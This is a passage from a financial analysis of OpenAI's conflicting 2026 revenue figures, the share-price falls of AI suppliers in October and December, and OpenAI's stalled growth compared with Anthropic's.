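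That match is suggestive, but bankers could have set the price without using a gross figure. In the same talks, OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue would reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, and $1.4 trillion is 20 times $70 billion. The price might also have had little to do with the May round. People expected Anthropic to list at $2 trillion, or 31 times its July run rate, so 28 times OpenAI's net revenue would have seemed modest by comparison.

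Landymore (2026) supports the second reading more directly in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, writing that investors were frustrated by the company's opaque finances and had not forgotten the $20 billion drop. Landymore also says that OpenAI itself gave investors the higher figure a month before the lower one, although other outlets dispute that the higher figure came from the company. It is believable that investors were frustrated with the company's disclosure, but they could demand a discount for that reason even if none of them had relied on the wrong number.

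The first reading is better supported for the professional investors in the round, because they had the documents and some of them paid after the correction. The higher figure is more likely to have misled people outside the talks. In March, OpenAI announced that several exchange-traded funds, which anyone with a brokerage account can buy, would hold its shares. People who bought into those funds between 29 September and 8 October had only the press reports to rely on. OpenAI was one of many holdings in each fund, so the mistake probably cost them little.

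## Decide what the lower figure says about demand

Investors seem to have treated a dispute over accounting as news about demand for AI. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 1.25% on 8 October, the day the Financial Times published the lower figure. It was the index's worst day since mid-August, according to Wheatley. Shares in companies that supply AI developers fell further. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost about 8%. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 2.9%.

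### From OpenAI's revenue to its suppliers' shares

Customers pay OpenAI, which rents computing power from companies such as Oracle. Those companies buy chips, servers and networking parts from suppliers such as Nvidia. A supplier's share price depends on the sales investors expect years ahead. OpenAI has promised to buy far more computing power than its current revenue could pay for, so suppliers can count on those sales only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep lending it the difference.

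Other news also moved prices that day. The Nasdaq had opened lower before the Financial Times report appeared. US crude oil rose 3.6% after reports that the Trump administration was considering large military operations against Iran. Yields on long-term US government bonds were close to their highest in 24 years, which makes shares less attractive. Broadcom, another chipmaker, was arranging $50 billion of financing for OpenAI, and Oracle was also trying to raise money, according to Yicai's *纳指、标普两连阴* (2026), a Chinese market report. Investors worried that so much borrowing by technology companies would make capital scarce, which could explain part of the fall in Broadcom's and Oracle's shares.

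The revenue report still probably caused much of the fall in AI shares. Their losses grew after it came out, and technology was the weakest part of the market. Technology companies in the S&P 500 fell 1.78%, while six of the index's eleven sectors rose, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as oil price surges* (2026). Expensive oil and high bond yields would normally hurt a wider range of companies. But the overall fall was small. The Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both stayed near the records they had set earlier that week, when the higher revenue figure was still circulating, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 345 Points as OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks*.

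### The same customers, the same money

If partner sales explain the gap, people and businesses were spending about $68 billion a year on OpenAI's models in September, and the lower figure reflects a different way of counting sales rather than weaker demand. The higher figure would then be the better measure of demand because it includes customers who buy through Microsoft.

OpenAI grew very strongly in the third quarter, by 77% overall and 107% in sales to businesses. Its annualized revenue rose by about $22 billion, slightly more than the total at the end of 2025. Four quarters of 77% growth would multiply revenue almost tenfold. Investors who had last heard the $40 billion figure reported in mid-August would have been pleased to hear $50 billion, and only those who had since believed the $70 billion figure had a reason to be disappointed.

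This argument is right that a change of method does not change demand. It is weaker about what investors should have believed, because it assumes that someone had measured the partner sales. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, but nobody has published how much it sells. If an investor produced the higher figure by applying a growth rate to an old total, as The Information's account suggests, the $18 billion gap does not measure anything. Demand would still have been the same on 7 October as on 9 October, but investors would have been right to lower their estimate of it.

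The higher figure also makes double counting easy. Microsoft presumably includes its sales of OpenAI's models in its own AI revenue, so adding that revenue to OpenAI's $68 billion to estimate total spending on AI would count the same $18 billion twice.

### What OpenAI can spend

A supplier waiting for OpenAI to pay a bill cares about the money OpenAI keeps. Oracle signed a $300 billion data-center deal with OpenAI in 2025, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. If OpenAI paid that evenly over five years, it would owe $60 billion a year. Revenue of $68 billion would cover the bill and leave $8 billion for everything else, but revenue of $50 billion would not cover it. Money that customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models does not help OpenAI pay Oracle if Microsoft keeps all of it.

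On this reading, the fall in suppliers' shares was reasonable even if demand had not changed. Anyone who had treated $68 billion as OpenAI's income had overestimated its ability to pay by 36%. Investors also had reason to pay less for the shares because they were less sure of the numbers behind them. The figure they watched most closely had been wrong, or at least mislabeled, for nine days, and they had no public accounts to check it against.

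The August figure may have been unreliable as well. According to 鲍's *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI's documents put annualized revenue at about $30 billion at the end of July, when the press had reported about $40 billion. The August figure reportedly included OpenAI's old 20% share of Microsoft's sales, but that can hardly explain a $10 billion difference. Microsoft would have had to sell $50 billion of OpenAI's models a year, more than its whole AI business brought in that spring. The summary may have the date wrong, since annualized revenue was probably about $28 billion at the end of June. If the date is right, the press had been overstating OpenAI's revenue by about a third since August.

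This reading is weak because it treats all suppliers alike. When a customer uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft needs chips to run it, and Nvidia can sell them to Microsoft. Partner sales therefore create demand for Nvidia's products, even though they are mostly not income for OpenAI. Oracle gains nothing from such a sale if the model runs on Microsoft's machines, and it depends on OpenAI to pay for the data centers Oracle has promised to build. The net figure is therefore the right one for judging Oracle's contract, while the gross figure is more relevant to Nvidia. Oracle fell almost twice as much as Nvidia on 8 October, which is consistent with this distinction, but Intel, another chipmaker, fell 5.3%, so traders were probably not drawing it very carefully.

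OpenAI can also pay suppliers with money raised from investors, as it has been doing. It therefore needs less revenue to cover this year's bills, but investors will keep providing money only if they expect revenue to grow.

### The $70 billion target

Investors could not tell from either reading whether OpenAI would keep growing after September. The company's year-end forecast of $70 billion or more relied mostly on growth in sales to businesses, according to Dina. Semafor presented the forecast as an attempt to calm investors (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*). But OpenAI had shared it in its funding talks, possibly before the lower figure leaked.

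To go from $50 billion to $70 billion in a quarter, OpenAI had to grow 40%, or about 12% a month. It had averaged 21% a month from July to September, so the target allowed for a considerable slowdown.

On 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue had been about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. A steady climb to $70 billion would have reached about $63 billion by then, and $50 billion is 20% below that, so the internal outlook was probably the same plan OpenAI had shown investors. To meet it, annualized revenue would have to grow 40% in December.

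Another possibility is that OpenAI told investors to expect more than it was planning for internally. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) describes the shortfall as relative to a fourth-quarter target. If that target was for the end of December, it was only about $62 billion, less than investors had been told to expect.

### Why growth stopped

The Journal's sources at least partly blame GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released on 17 November. Several early testers disliked it. According to Forlini, one wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. A poor reception could have hurt sales in the last two weeks of November, but it cannot explain why revenue was flat for the six or seven weeks before the release.

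An earlier setback fits October better. By 8 October, OpenAI had paused the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's internal safety standards, 鲍 reports. Customers who might have bought more to use the new model had to wait. Nobody has reported how many sales OpenAI lost as a result, so the pause is only a plausible explanation. Forlini also mentions competition from Google's Neon model, but Neon appeared in late November, too late to matter much.

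OpenAI told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It pointed to its advertising, its cybersecurity products and the doubling of its enterprise run rate in the third quarter, and said the technology was still very early in realizing its economic potential. None of this contradicts the Journal's report. The enterprise figure covers July to September, before the flat period began, and advertising is still a small part of total revenue. If revenue had grown strongly in October and November, OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to give a newer figure, although a private company may have other reasons for withholding it.

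### The second fall in share prices

AI shares fell again on 4 December, and most fell further than they had in October. The December figures for AMD, Broadcom and Micron in the table come from The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

| | 8 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.25% | −2.37% |
| CoreWeave | −8% | −12.2% |
| Oracle | −5.5% | −9.5% |
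| AMD | −3.9% | −8.0% |
| Broadcom | −4.4% | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | −7.8% |
| Micron | −4.8% | −4.5% |

Nvidia's fall is a poor measure of how investors reacted to OpenAI's revenue, because Nvidia had serious problems of its own. Semafor had reported that it would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly report. The day before, senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of its chips. Reuters named the filing as the main cause of the market's fall and linked OpenAI's revenue to the losses in other AI shares (*Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, The Straits Times, 2026). Some of those shares may also have fallen because investors feared tighter chip export controls.

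New figures that day also showed that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. But a general fear of recession does not fit the price moves. Most shares outside technology rose, according to the AP story in The Korea Times, *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

Anthropic's shares, already about 45% above their November listing price, closed 4.1% higher. If investors had concluded that demand for AI as a whole was failing, they should have sold Anthropic too. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thought OpenAI's flat revenue challenged the belief that demand for AI is growing exponentially. But he thought demand was more likely to be shifting between companies than collapsing, because Anthropic was still growing well.

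### Comparing one measure with itself

The December report is evidence about growth in a way that the October report was not. A reported revenue figure *F* can be written as

*F* = *k* × *D*

where *D* is what customers spend on OpenAI's products and *k* is the share of that spending that the accounting method counts. In October, newspapers compared two figures for the same month. *D* was the same in both, so if both were accurate, the difference could only come from *k*. In December, the Journal compared September with November using what appears to be one method. If *k* stayed the same, the ratio of the two figures shows how *D* changed, and it barely changed at all.

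*k* could have changed. If customers switched from buying directly to buying through Microsoft, OpenAI's net revenue would stay flat while their total spending grew. If total spending rose 5% a month from $68 billion in September, it would have reached about $75 billion in November. For OpenAI's portion to stay at $50 billion, the partners' portion would have had to grow from $18 billion to $25 billion, or 39% in two months. That is possible but very fast, and no outlet has reported such a shift.

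Rounding could also hide some growth. If "close to $50 billion" meant $48 billion in September and "about $50 billion" meant $52 billion in November, revenue grew 8%. That is still far less than the 25% OpenAI needed by then to stay on course for $70 billion.

The billing fault that led OpenAI to undercharge GPT-6.2 users for about eight days in November cannot explain the shortfall either. A $12 billion gap in annualized revenue is $1 billion a month. OpenAI takes in only about $1.1 billion from all its products in eight days, so the fault would have had to eliminate almost all of its revenue for that period.

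The Journal's sources were anonymous, as were those behind most of the earlier figures, but a named executive also gave its figure some support. On 10 November, almost six weeks after the end of September, Friar put the run rate at about $50 billion. Friar may have been repeating the September number, but if revenue had been rising by 12% a month, the run rate would have passed $55 billion by the end of October, and a company trying to raise money would have had good reason to mention that.

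Two months is also a short time, and a company whose sales rise with each successful launch, as OpenAI's did in July, will have quiet months between launches. Annualized revenue still grew by an average of about 12% a month over the five months from June to November, a rate that would nearly quadruple it in a year. But if all of that growth came before October, the average is a poor guide to December.

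Flat revenue does not necessarily mean flat use, either. 鲍 notes that the cost of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process and their developers charge for, has kept falling. If OpenAI's prices fell by 10% while customers used 11% more, its revenue would hardly change, but it would need more computing. That would make it harder for OpenAI to pay Oracle, though it would help chip sales. OpenAI has not published the usage figures that would show whether this happened.

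### Anthropic in the same months

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October to about $81 billion, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That is an increase of 14%. Anthropic's figure is gross and OpenAI's is net, but the two companies' growth rates are still comparable if partners' share of Anthropic's sales did not change much during October.

The two companies' growth seems to have moved in opposite directions. Anthropic grew only 9%, from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, while OpenAI was growing very quickly. In October, Anthropic sped up and OpenAI apparently stalled. This pattern fits businesses moving their spending to whichever company had the better model at the time, but it doesn't prove that they did, because many customers use both and no published figures track individual customers from one to the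 other.

If OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and October, its combined total with Anthropic grew from $121 billion to $131 billion, or about 8% in a month. The total mixes gross and net figures, but subtracting 17% from Anthropic's revenue for its partners' fees gives almost the same growth rate. At that pace, combined revenue would reach about two and a half times its starting level in a year. That growth would be hard to explain if demand for AI had stopped growing in October.

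The comparison does not extend to November because Anthropic has not published a figure for that month. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes that the filing with the $81 billion figure also included a warning that growth could slow sharply. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this kind of growth can stop quickly, as OpenAI's did in the autumn.
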